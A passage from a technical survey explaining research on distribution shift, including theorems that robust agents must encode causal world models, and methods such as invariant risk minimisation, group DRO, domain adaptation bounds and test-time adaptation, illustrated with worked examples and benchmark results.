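The outsider doesn't know the figure of $-0.4$, but sees the doctor change her decision at $q = 5/6$. At that point the two options must be equally good. If $v$ is the drug's unknown value to vaccinated patients, then $\tfrac{5}{6}v + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 2 = 0$, which gives $v = -0.4$. Since $v = 3p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of vaccinated patients with inflammation, $p$ must be 20%.

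The outsider can repeat this with an outbreak that infects everybody, $\text{do}(X=1)$, mixed with a treatment that prevents all inflammation, $\text{do}(Y=0)$. Now the doctor switches when the infected make up $5/12$ of the ward, which implies an inflammation rate of 80%. The rate depends on infection, so infection must cause inflammation. Mixing ordinary patients with patients who cannot become inflamed gives a switching point of $2/3$ and an overall inflammation rate of 50%. Only an infection rate of 50% is consistent with all three results. The outsider now has the whole model, although the doctor only ever prescribed or withheld a drug. The general proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes in the same way.

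Regret makes the switching points less precise. A doctor whose regret could be as high as 0.1 per patient might change her decision anywhere between $q = 0.79$ and $q = 0.875$ on the first ward, so the outsider's estimate of the inflammation rate would fall between about 16% and 24%. With the same limit on regret, the estimate for infected patients would fall between about 73% and 89%, and the causal link would still be obvious. If infection raised the rate only from 20% to 22%, the two ranges would overlap and the outsider could miss the link.

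Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow at random. Even when they let the agent's regret reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They computed each optimal policy and added errors to it instead of training agents, so the simulation tests how well the procedure tolerates regret, but not whether training produces agents robust enough for the theorem to apply.

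The theorems also limit what anyone can learn from data. The hospital's records fit both arrows equally well, so even with infinitely many of them, a doctor could not work out what to do on a vaccinated ward. A learning algorithm cannot guarantee low regret there unless it has other data or makes a correct assumption about the cause. Unlabelled data from new environments can be enough in principle. A doctor who saw the inflammation rate fall after a vaccination campaign would know which way the arrow pointed. Some training methods try to use differences between environments in this way.

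### What the proof assumes

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent has low regret under every shift in a very large set. A variable with two values has four local interventions (leave it alone, fix it at 0, fix it at 1 or flip it), so an environment with twenty such variables has $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, combinations, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learnt part of the causal model, which seems plausible, but they do not prove it.

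The set also leaves out some changes that a generalist system would meet, namely new tasks, new variables and biased selection of the cases that reach it.

One of the two conditions on the environment is that the best policy must depend on the environment's probabilities. If the drug were free and harmless, the doctor could prescribe it to everyone on every ward with zero regret while knowing nothing about infection. The theorem excludes such tasks because adapting to them is trivial, so a system can sometimes be robust without a causal model if it has found a rule that works everywhere.

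The phrase "almost all" excludes environments in which causal effects cancel out exactly. For example, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but not its average, in a task where only the average matters. No decision would then reveal the variable's influence. If an environment's probabilities and utilities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, exact cancellation would have zero probability. That is fairly reassuring, but people deliberately tune some environments so that effects cancel. A heating system, for instance, is meant to offset the effect of the weather on a room's temperature.

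The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because adapting to a shift is easier with that information. An agent that does well without the information could also do well with it, simply by ignoring it, so it too must have the knowledge that the theorem shows to be necessary.

However, a causal model is no longer sufficient when the shift is hidden. Suppose the doctor has a perfect causal model but doesn't know whether she is on the vaccinated ward or the one where everybody is infected. If she always prescribes the drug, her regret is 0.4 on the vaccinated ward. If she never prescribes it, her regret is 1.4 on the infected ward. Her best compromise is to prescribe it to a random 78% of patients, which leaves a regret of 0.31 on both wards. To do better, she would need to tell the wards apart.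 So a system that faces hidden shifts has to detect them as well as understand them, and the theorems do not show how it could.

The other condition is that the agent's decision must not affect any of the other variables that determine its utility. This is true of most classifiers but not of robots or most agents that act over many steps. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify their proofs and expected others could remove it.

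In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that the result also holds when an agent's actions affect its environment, which is called mediation. Their example is a robot in an industrial plant that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. They give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies and can also use causal facts that are already known. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment, and they apply the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. This brings the theory much closer to generalist agents, but the algorithm needs optimal policies, so it is still hard to use on a real robot.

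### New goals in a familiar environment

A generalist system also has to pursue new goals in an environment it already knows. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what this requires. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change.

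The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. A goal's *depth*, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's *failure rate*, $\delta$, now measures its shortfall relative to the best possible agent. The agent's chance of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. With a failure rate of 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

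The proof again looks for the point at which the agent changes its choice. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability $p$ when pushed. An outsider gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then push the door 50 times and have it open *at most* $k$ times;
- raise its right arm, then push the door 50 times and have it open *more than* $k$ times.

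The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome. The arm it raises shows which outcome it chose. When $k$ is low, a competent robot raises its right arm. As the outsider increases $k$, the robot switches to its left arm at about the median number of openings. If it switches at $k = 25$, $p$ must be close to a half.

Each push adds two sub-goals (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result), and raising an arm adds one. Fifty pushes therefore make a goal of depth 101. For a general goal depth and failure rate, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ satisfies

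$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of zero, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 1}} = \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$$

So the outsider's estimate would be between about 0.43 and 0.57. The bound is cautious in this case because the median number of successes in 50 attempts is always within one of the average, so a perfect agent would reveal the probability to within 0.02.

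The bound is more informative for imperfect agents. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has $\delta = 0.9$, and the error could be as large as 0.22 at depth 101. If it kept up that rate on every goal of depth 1,001, the error would again be at most 0.07. Even an agent that usually fails therefore needs an accurate model to maintain its success rate on long goals.

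Rare events are an exception. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent might behave as though the event never happened and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. So an agent can be general in this sense and still be unprepared for the rare but harmful surprises that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

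Agents with only immediate goals do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved by the very next state, even a perfect agent's policy does not narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal. If the left switch is at least as likely as the right one to turn on a lamp, pressing the left switch is optimal whether it works 90% of the time or 2%.

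This is consistent with the 2024 result, where a doctor with a single immediate decision revealed a whole causal model. There, the outsider could vary the mixture of patients on her ward and so find the exact point at which two options became equally good. In a fixed environment, the outsider can find such a point by setting long goals and adjusting their target.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, a planner that knows how each of its actions changes the joint probability of infection and inflammation can pursue any goal involving them without knowing which causes the other, because it only has to predict the effects of its own actions. If someone else introduces a vaccine, the planner needs to know which causes the other to predict what will happen. A system's success on many tasks in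 one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will cope when the setting changes.

The researchers tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, so the method can work even on agents that are competent only on average. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can extract a model from an agent that has one, but leaves open whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire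 one.

### Does the system contain the model?

These theorems all concern what an outsider could work out from an agent's behaviour. The agent need not contain the recovered model as a distinct part. For example, a card listing the doctor's switching points of $5/6$, $5/12$ and $2/3$ would contain enough information to reconstruct the entire causal model, but a clerk could follow the card without knowing that infection causes inflammation.

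Decision theory has a well-known parallel. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, an observer can construct a utility function that the person acts as if she were maximising. It doesn't follow that she calculates utilities in her head. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own result, which they say proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also say that the result supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

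The outsider also supplies much of the recovered causal model, because the 2024 procedure starts with a list of the relevant variables and the agent's utility function. It finds the causal relations among those variables but cannot show that the agent divides the world into the same ones.

The card is a less plausible explanation when there are many variables. No training set could supply a separate entry for each of a trillion combinations of interventions. A system that did well on nearly all of them would almost certainly have compressed the information somehow, and a causal model is an efficient way to do that. This is a practical argument, though, and not part of the theorems.

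Examining a system's internal activity gives more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution, which would not happen with a lookup table for familiar games. But a representation of the current board is less than a world model in the 2025 sense, which must also predict what each action will lead to. Othello is also a small, fully specified world, so the experiment is only modest evidence about language models in general.

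The difference between encoding a world model and representing one affects what developers should conclude. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations. Richens and colleagues reply that no agent can generalise to long tasks without learning a world model, and that this removes a key motivation for "model-free" methods, which train a policy directly. Their theorem shows that these methods cannot avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment behaves. But a directly trained policy could learn this implicitly, so the theorem doesn't show that model-free methods will fail. Whether a separate, explicit model is easier to learn is an empirical question.

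Richens and colleagues also see a benefit for safety. If a capable agent's behaviour encodes an accurate world model, developers could extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans, even in areas that people do not yet understand. The current method is too slow for this because it recovers one transition probability at a time, and an environment with a hundred on-off features has about $10^{30}$ states. They call for procedures that scale better. The extracted model could also be least reliable about rare transitions, which a safety check would particularly need to cover.

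### Do present systems meet the conditions?

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 experiments tested a language model or a physical robot against the theorems' premises. The premises require a limit on regret for every shift or every goal in a huge set, so they would be very hard to confirm but much easier to refute, since one case with high regret is enough. For example, the Go program KataGo has superb average results, but its worst-case regret is large because a specially trained opponent can reliably beat it. Very little about what KataGo has learnt could therefore be inferred from a theorem about worst-case regret.

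If an attacker finds even one permitted shift that ruins an agent's performance, the theorems don't guarantee that the agent has learnt an accurate model. It may still have learnt most of the model, as the 2025 experiment with partly incompetent agents suggests, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

A system could also start without the knowledge it needs and acquire it by experimenting in the new environment. Richens and Everitt's interpretation of their result concerns agents that adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and information about what has changed. Richens and colleagues accept that some learning by experiment will be necessary wherever the world is too complex to model beforehand, and that the speed at which an agent can interact with its environment limits this learning. A program that recommends films can test recommendations on its users and correct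 itself within days. A doctor on a new ward cannot prescribe drugs at random to find out what causes what, so she has to bring most of her causal knowledge with her.

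## Can a system be trained to rely on what stays the same across environments?

A doctor could learn whether infection causes inflammation by comparing an ordinary ward with a vaccinated one, but not from one hospital's records. Several training methods use the same idea. The developer collects data from several environments and trains the system to rely on features whose link with the right answer holds in all of them. Richens and Everitt prove that, for a broad class of tasks, a robust system needs causal knowledge, and these methods might be a way to acquire some of it.

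### A bound on error in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a developer who has labelled data from one environment, the source $S$, and wants to use the system in another, the target $T$. For any rule $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that the system could learn, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

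The first term on the right is the rule's error rate in the source, which ordinary training reduces.

The second term measures how much the inputs have changed. Take any two rules in the class and find how often they disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. Half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. This requires no labels, so a developer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is small. (The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.)

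The third term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single rule in the class achieves over the two environments. If it is large, no rule in the class works well in both, and we cannot expect training on the source to find a good rule for the target. Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the target, so the developer has to assume it is small.

In the earlier example, where the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the pictures are the same in both worlds, so the divergence is zero. A perfect classifier also has no error in the source. But $\lambda$ is 1, because a rule that labels a picture correctly in one world labels it wrongly in the other. Every rule is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, and a method can do better only by assuming in advance which world the system will enter.

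### Coloured digits

Such assumptions are easier to compare on a task whose core and spurious features are known. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made one from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape can be right only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

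ERM pools the two training environments. With equal amounts of data from each, a colour rule is right 85% of the time and a shape rule 75%. Using both cues doesn't improve the accuracy, because colour is the more reliable guide whenever they disagree. ERM therefore selects a rule whose answers follow colour, and this rule is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. The neural network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. (Since no rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85%, the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels.)

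The bound does not help here. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so the second term is 0.375. The best single rule for both environments is the shape rule, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The bound on the colour rule's test error is then $0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5$, or more than 100%. The bound for the shape rule is even higher, because its training error is higher and the other two terms are the same for every rule in the class. If the system could see only shape, the divergence would be zero and the bound would fall to 75%. That is still far above the true error of 25%, but the drop suggests that developers should change the features the system uses.

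### Matching features across environments

A neural network can be split into a featuriser $\phi$, which turns an input into a list of features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. An earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, suggested that good features are crucial to adaptation. One way to reduce the divergence is to learn features that have the same distribution in every environment.

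Domain-adversarial neural networks do this by adding a second classifier, $D$, which tries to identify the environment from the features. With $R^e$ for the risk in environment $e$ and $L_{\text{env}}$ for the loss of $D$, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{D}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\phi) \;-\; \beta\, L_{\text{env}}(D\circ\phi)$$

Training alternates between improving $D$ and adjusting the featuriser so that the answers get better and the environments become harder to tell apart. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between better answers and harder-to-distinguish environments. A simpler method, CORAL, penalises differences between environments in the features' means and covariances.

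Matching fails when the features should differ between environments. In the earlier example, half the patients on the ward are sick, compared with 1% of people in the screening programme. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the classifier must flag the same share of people in both. If it flags 20%, it misclassifies at least 30% of the people on the ward and at least 19% of those in the screening programme. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 49 percentage points.

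The coloured digits task shows another weakness of matching. About half of the images are red in every environment, so colour already has the same distribution everywhere. A system could use colour alone, satisfy the matching requirement and score 85% in training. Variants that match the features separately for each label would reject colour, because the share of red images within a class differs between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that such a method could solve their task, but point out that it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

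### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) leaves the features alone and changes the way training weighs mistakes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimise the loss on the worst one:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

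Here $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a training example and compute the system's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
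4. Adjust the system to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 2.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so training concentrates on them until their losses fall.

The choice of groups determines what the system learns. If the developer of a coloured-digit classifier uses the two training environments as groups, the colour rule's worst-group accuracy is 80% and the shape rule's is 75%, so group DRO selects colour, as ERM does. If the developer instead makes four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of them, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in all four. Group DRO then selects shape, but only because the developer already suspected colour and recorded it.

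When developers know the spurious feature, the gains can be large. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network trained with ERM correctly classified 97.3% of all test images but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

At first, group DRO did no better than ERM on a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour. Both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups, so no group had a high training loss to reduce. The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by stopping training early or strongly penalising large parameters. After tuning, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on the bird dataset and from 47.8% to 88.9%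 on the celebrity dataset. On a language task of judging whether one sentence contradicted another, it rose from 66.4% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Much of the gain on images came from rebalancing the data. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0% on the bird images and 83.3% on the celebrity images, although on the language task it was slightly worse than ERM's. The results are good evidence that group DRO protects known minority groups, but they don't show that it would help in a new hospital, because the worst group in all three datasets also appeared in training.

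### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find the stable features without being told which ones are suspect. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features $\Phi$ on which the same classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w}\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

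Colour fails this condition because the best colour-only classifier should be 80% confident in the first training environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single one is best in both. The best shape-only classifier should be 75% confident in each.

The constraint is hard to enforce because it requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty of strength $\kappa$:

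$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \kappa\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and $w$ is a dummy number that multiplies its output. The gradient is zero if making all the answers slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. In effect, the penalty checks whether the predictor's confidence is right in each environment separately.

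For the coloured digits, the calculation is short. Suppose a rule relies on one cue, is always $c$ confident in its answer and is right in a share $q_e$ of cases. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is

$$\ln\!\Big(\frac{c}{1-c}\Big)\,(c-q_e)$$

ERM sets the colour rule's confidence to 85%, which is too high in one environment and too low in the other. The gradients are $+0.087$ and $-0.087$, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. The shape rule has no penalty at 75% confidence. Its loss over the two environments is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for colour, so its total loss including the penalty is lower once $\kappa$ exceeds about 19. However, ERM would get the lowest loss by using shape to adjust its confidence in colour, and the shape rule beats that combination only when $\kappa$ exceeds about 62, so the penalty must be quite strong to prevent reliance on the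 spurious feature.

A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. An ERM network trained only on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test environment. IRM therefore achieved most of the possible test accuracy with only two training environments and no instruction to ignore colour.

### Too few environments, or environments too alike

Success with two environments depends on having few spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features keep a fixed relationship with the label, while $d_e$ spurious features vary between environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its best solution uses spurious features.

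This happens because spurious features can compensate for each other. Suppose a picture has two spurious features, colour and brightness, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In the first environment, colour averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, while brightness averages +1 and −1. In the second environment, these averages are swapped between the two features. Their sum averages +3 and −3 in both environments, so the same classifier is best for it in both and it satisfies IRM's criterion. The sum is right about 98% of the time in training. A core feature that averaged +1 and −1 would be right only 84% of the time, so it looks worse. If both correlations change sign in a third environment, the sum is right about 2% of the time.

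A photograph could have thousands of spurious features, and few developers have thousands of distinct environments.

For non-linear systems, more environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that relies only on the stable features when inputs are near the training data and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$, so a developer might need exponentially many examples to distinguish it from a truly invariant predictor. It fails just as ERM does in an environment far enough from those in training. The proof shows that the IRM objective can accept this predictor, but not that training would usually produce one like it. The coloured digits avoid the problem because red and green versions of every digit appear in training.

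### Tests against well-tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, group DRO and several forms of feature matching. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets. For each dataset, they hid one environment, trained on the others and repeated this for every environment, using 45,900 neural networks in total. ERM with a modern network and careful tuning performed as well as the best specialised methods.

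ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. That comparison was not entirely fair, because much of the earlier work had used smaller networks. DomainBed's comparison is more convincing because it tested every method with 20 random settings for each test environment.

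Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that a developer has to choose settings such as $\kappa$ without labelled data from the new environment. Suppose the developer of the coloured-digit classifier sets aside some images from each training environment and picks the model that does best on them. Colour scores 85% on these images and shape 75%, so this procedure favours setting $\kappa$ to zero. Holding out one whole training environment doesn't help, because colour still scores 80% or 90% there. Only labelled images from the test environment would favour shape, and a developer who had those would not need to guess what stays the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

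Koh and colleagues got a similar result on WILDS, the collection of natural shifts between hospitals, cameras and other real settings. Accuracy was substantially lower outside the training environments, and existing methods did not close the gap.

Results can also depend on how strong the shift is. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, trained networks with ERM and more than 20 other algorithms on clean digits and digits with very slight noise. For each algorithm, they took the models that did best at a moderate noise level and tested them on noisier images. One of the algorithms was Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the noise's standard deviation on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

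| Method | Small network, noise 0.32 | Small network, noise 0.48 | ResNet-50, noise 0.32 | ResNet-50, noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 54.8 |
| IRM | 78.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 | 56.6 |
| Group DRO | 74.0 | 29.9 | 82.4 | 30.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 26.6 |

Mixup did much better than ERM on the small network but worse on ResNet-50, a much larger one. The margins of error at the higher noise level reach about 15 points, but every method lost much of its accuracy after a modest increase in noise. A benchmark with a single level of shift could therefore give a misleading ranking.

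### Why one method rarely wins on both kinds of shift

The coloured digits show correlation shift, where the colours are familiar but their link with the label changes. The noisy digits show diversity shift, because the noise levels in the test never appeared in training.

The methods' assumptions plausibly explain why those that succeed on one kind of shift have tended to do poorly on the other. IRM compares how a feature relates to the label in different training environments, so it can detect a correlation that varies. It can't detect how its features will respond to a kind of image that no training environment contains, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor exploits this limitation. Blending or altering the training images can prepare a system for a wider range of inputs. But if the altered images keep their original colours, colour still predicts the label, and training does not discourage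 the system from using it. Randomly recolouring the digits would solve that problem, but the developer would have to know that colour was irrelevant.

Xin and colleagues tried to handle both kinds of shift by combining invariance with adversarial training. Other researchers continue to extend the invariance approach. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), for instance, applies it to learning features from unlabelled data.

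All these methods are hard to apply to generalist systems. Wang and colleagues argued in 2026 that no set of shifts fixed in advance can cover open-ended use, and that invariant learning needs environment labels and invariances that carry over to new settings. A group of hospitals can record which scanner produced each slide, but the developer of a language model trained on much of the web has no comparable list of environments. A user's request may also be unfamiliar in several ways at once. Wang and colleagues still regard the methods as useful components of a larger system. They offer arguments rather than new measurements, but their view is consistent with the mixed results on much simpler tasks.

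### Adapting after deployment

A developer can let the system adjust to a new environment instead of preparing it for every environment in advance. *Test-time adaptation* does this by using unlabelled inputs from the new environment to change the system's parameters or internal statistics.

The simplest form updates the means and standard deviations that many networks use to standardise their features. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. An input with a value of 14 was one standard deviation above the mean, so its standardised value was $+1$. A new camera halves every value, so the same object now produces a 7. With the old statistics, its standardised value becomes $(7-10)/4 = -0.75$, which wrongly places it below average. The new images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which can be measured without labels, and using these returns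 the standardised value to $+1$.

The same correction can do harm. If the feature is 14 for tumours and 6 for healthy tissue, and a specialist clinic sends only slides with tumours, the new mean is 14. Every standardised value becomes zero, and the system loses the information it needs to identify tumours. The method relies on the mix of patients staying the same when the camera changes.

Another form of adaptation trains the system on its own answers, often called pseudo-labels. This can help if most of the answers are right, but a digit classifier that relies on colour would mislabel 90% of the test images and then train on its mistakes. Wang and colleagues judge test-time adaptation effective for mild shifts, but point out that its training signal is only a stand-in for accuracy. The method also cannot supply facts missing from both the model and the new inputs, such as yesterday's news.

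With the right assumption, adaptation can do better than invariance. In the unlabelled test images, shape and colour agree only 30% of the time. Suppose a developer knows that shape is still right 75% of the time, that the two classes are equally common, and that the two cues make independent errors. If colour is right in a share $q$ of cases, the cues should agree in a share

$$0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q) = 0.25 + 0.5\,q$$

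Setting this equal to 0.30 gives $q = 0.1$. The system can now be right 90% of the time by answering the opposite of what colour suggests, compared with 75% for a perfectly invariant predictor.

But a developer who assumed that colour was still right 85% of the time could explain the same images equally well by concluding that shape was now right only 21% of the time. That developer's system would keep following colour and be right 10% of the time. A developer can therefore learn from unlabelled data that something has changed without learning which cue to trust.

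A few labels can settle the question. In ten labelled images from the test environment, colour would typically be right about once, compared with eight or nine times if it were still reliable. Ben-David and colleagues analyse how to combine such a small sample with a large amount of older data, by minimising a weighted average of the two error rates:

$$\alpha\,\hat{\varepsilon}_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\varepsilon}_S(h)$$

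The best weight $\alpha$ depends on the size of each sample and on how much the environments differ. When they differ greatly, it may be best to give most of the weight to the target sample, even if it is small. Wang and colleagues suggest going beyond adjusting the model by also letting the system look up information, use tools, decline to answer or ask a person. These options can provide evidence that unlabelled inputs lack, if the system can detect when it needs them.

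## Has training on broad data at large scale solved the problem of new environments?

A developer can train on a dataset so large and varied that few environments are completely unfamiliar, instead of looking for features that stay the same across environments. Models trained this way lose much less accuracy on many kinds of shifted data than earlier models did. The reason matters for a generalist system, because the models should also cope with settings that nobody has collected data from if they have learnt something that carries over, but may not if the "new" settings they were tested on were already in the training data.

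### Effective robustness

Better models tend to do better on everything, so a rise in accuracy on shifted data does not show that a model has become more robust. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency in two large studies of image classifiers. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022), these studies tested more than 200 models under very similar conditions, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. The models lost accuracy in a consistent pattern, so a model's accuracy on ordinary test images was a good predictor of its accuracy on shifted ones.

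*Effective robustness* is accuracy on shifted data beyond what this pattern predicts. If $\beta$ is a curve fitted to the results of many ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose a model is right on 75% of ordinary test images, and the curve predicts 63% on shifted images. If the model scores 70% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. A second model is right on 85% of ordinary images, and the curve predicts 74% on shifted images. If it scores 74%, it does better on shifted images than the first model, but its effective robustness is zero because it only matches the prediction.

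CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the best-known exception to the pattern. It learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and it can classify a photograph by choosing the best of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a big dog". It therefore needs no training on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that most classifiers of the time learned from. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a comparison between CLIP and a ResNet101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet until it matched CLIP's ordinary accuracy. The curve therefore predicted the same accuracy for both models on shifted images. The ResNet's accuracy fell as the test images became less like ImageNet, while CLIP remained fairly accurate.

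Feuer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model keeps under natural shifts such as bad weather, partly hidden objects and sketches. Only three of more than 200 models kept at least 90%: the largest CLIP model (94%) and two similar systems, ALIGN (98%) and BASIC (97%). Each was trained on at least 400 million captioned images. The amount of data does not explain the result by itself. SEER was trained on a billion images without captions and was more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet (86% compared with 76%), but it kept only 68% of that accuracy under natural shifts. CLIP's advantage also depended on the type of shift. Under artificial changes such as blur and noise, CLIP kept 68% of its accuracy, while a network trained without captions kept 82%.

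We can't tell from these figures whether captions made CLIP robust, because the models differed in their data, size and training method all at once. Li and colleagues report that a later study, by Fang and others in 2022, traced most of CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training data.

Comparison with this baseline also somewhat overstates CLIP's robustness. The curve comes largely from models trained on ImageNet, which have an advantage on ImageNet's own test images that they lose on other datasets. CLIP never had that advantage, so a small gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on sketches partly reflects that both collections were unfamiliar to it.

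### Learning more, or having seen the test

A diverse training set is more likely to contain examples similar to any given test data. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) raises the possibility that training on varied medical scans might help simply because it makes the test data "less" out of distribution.

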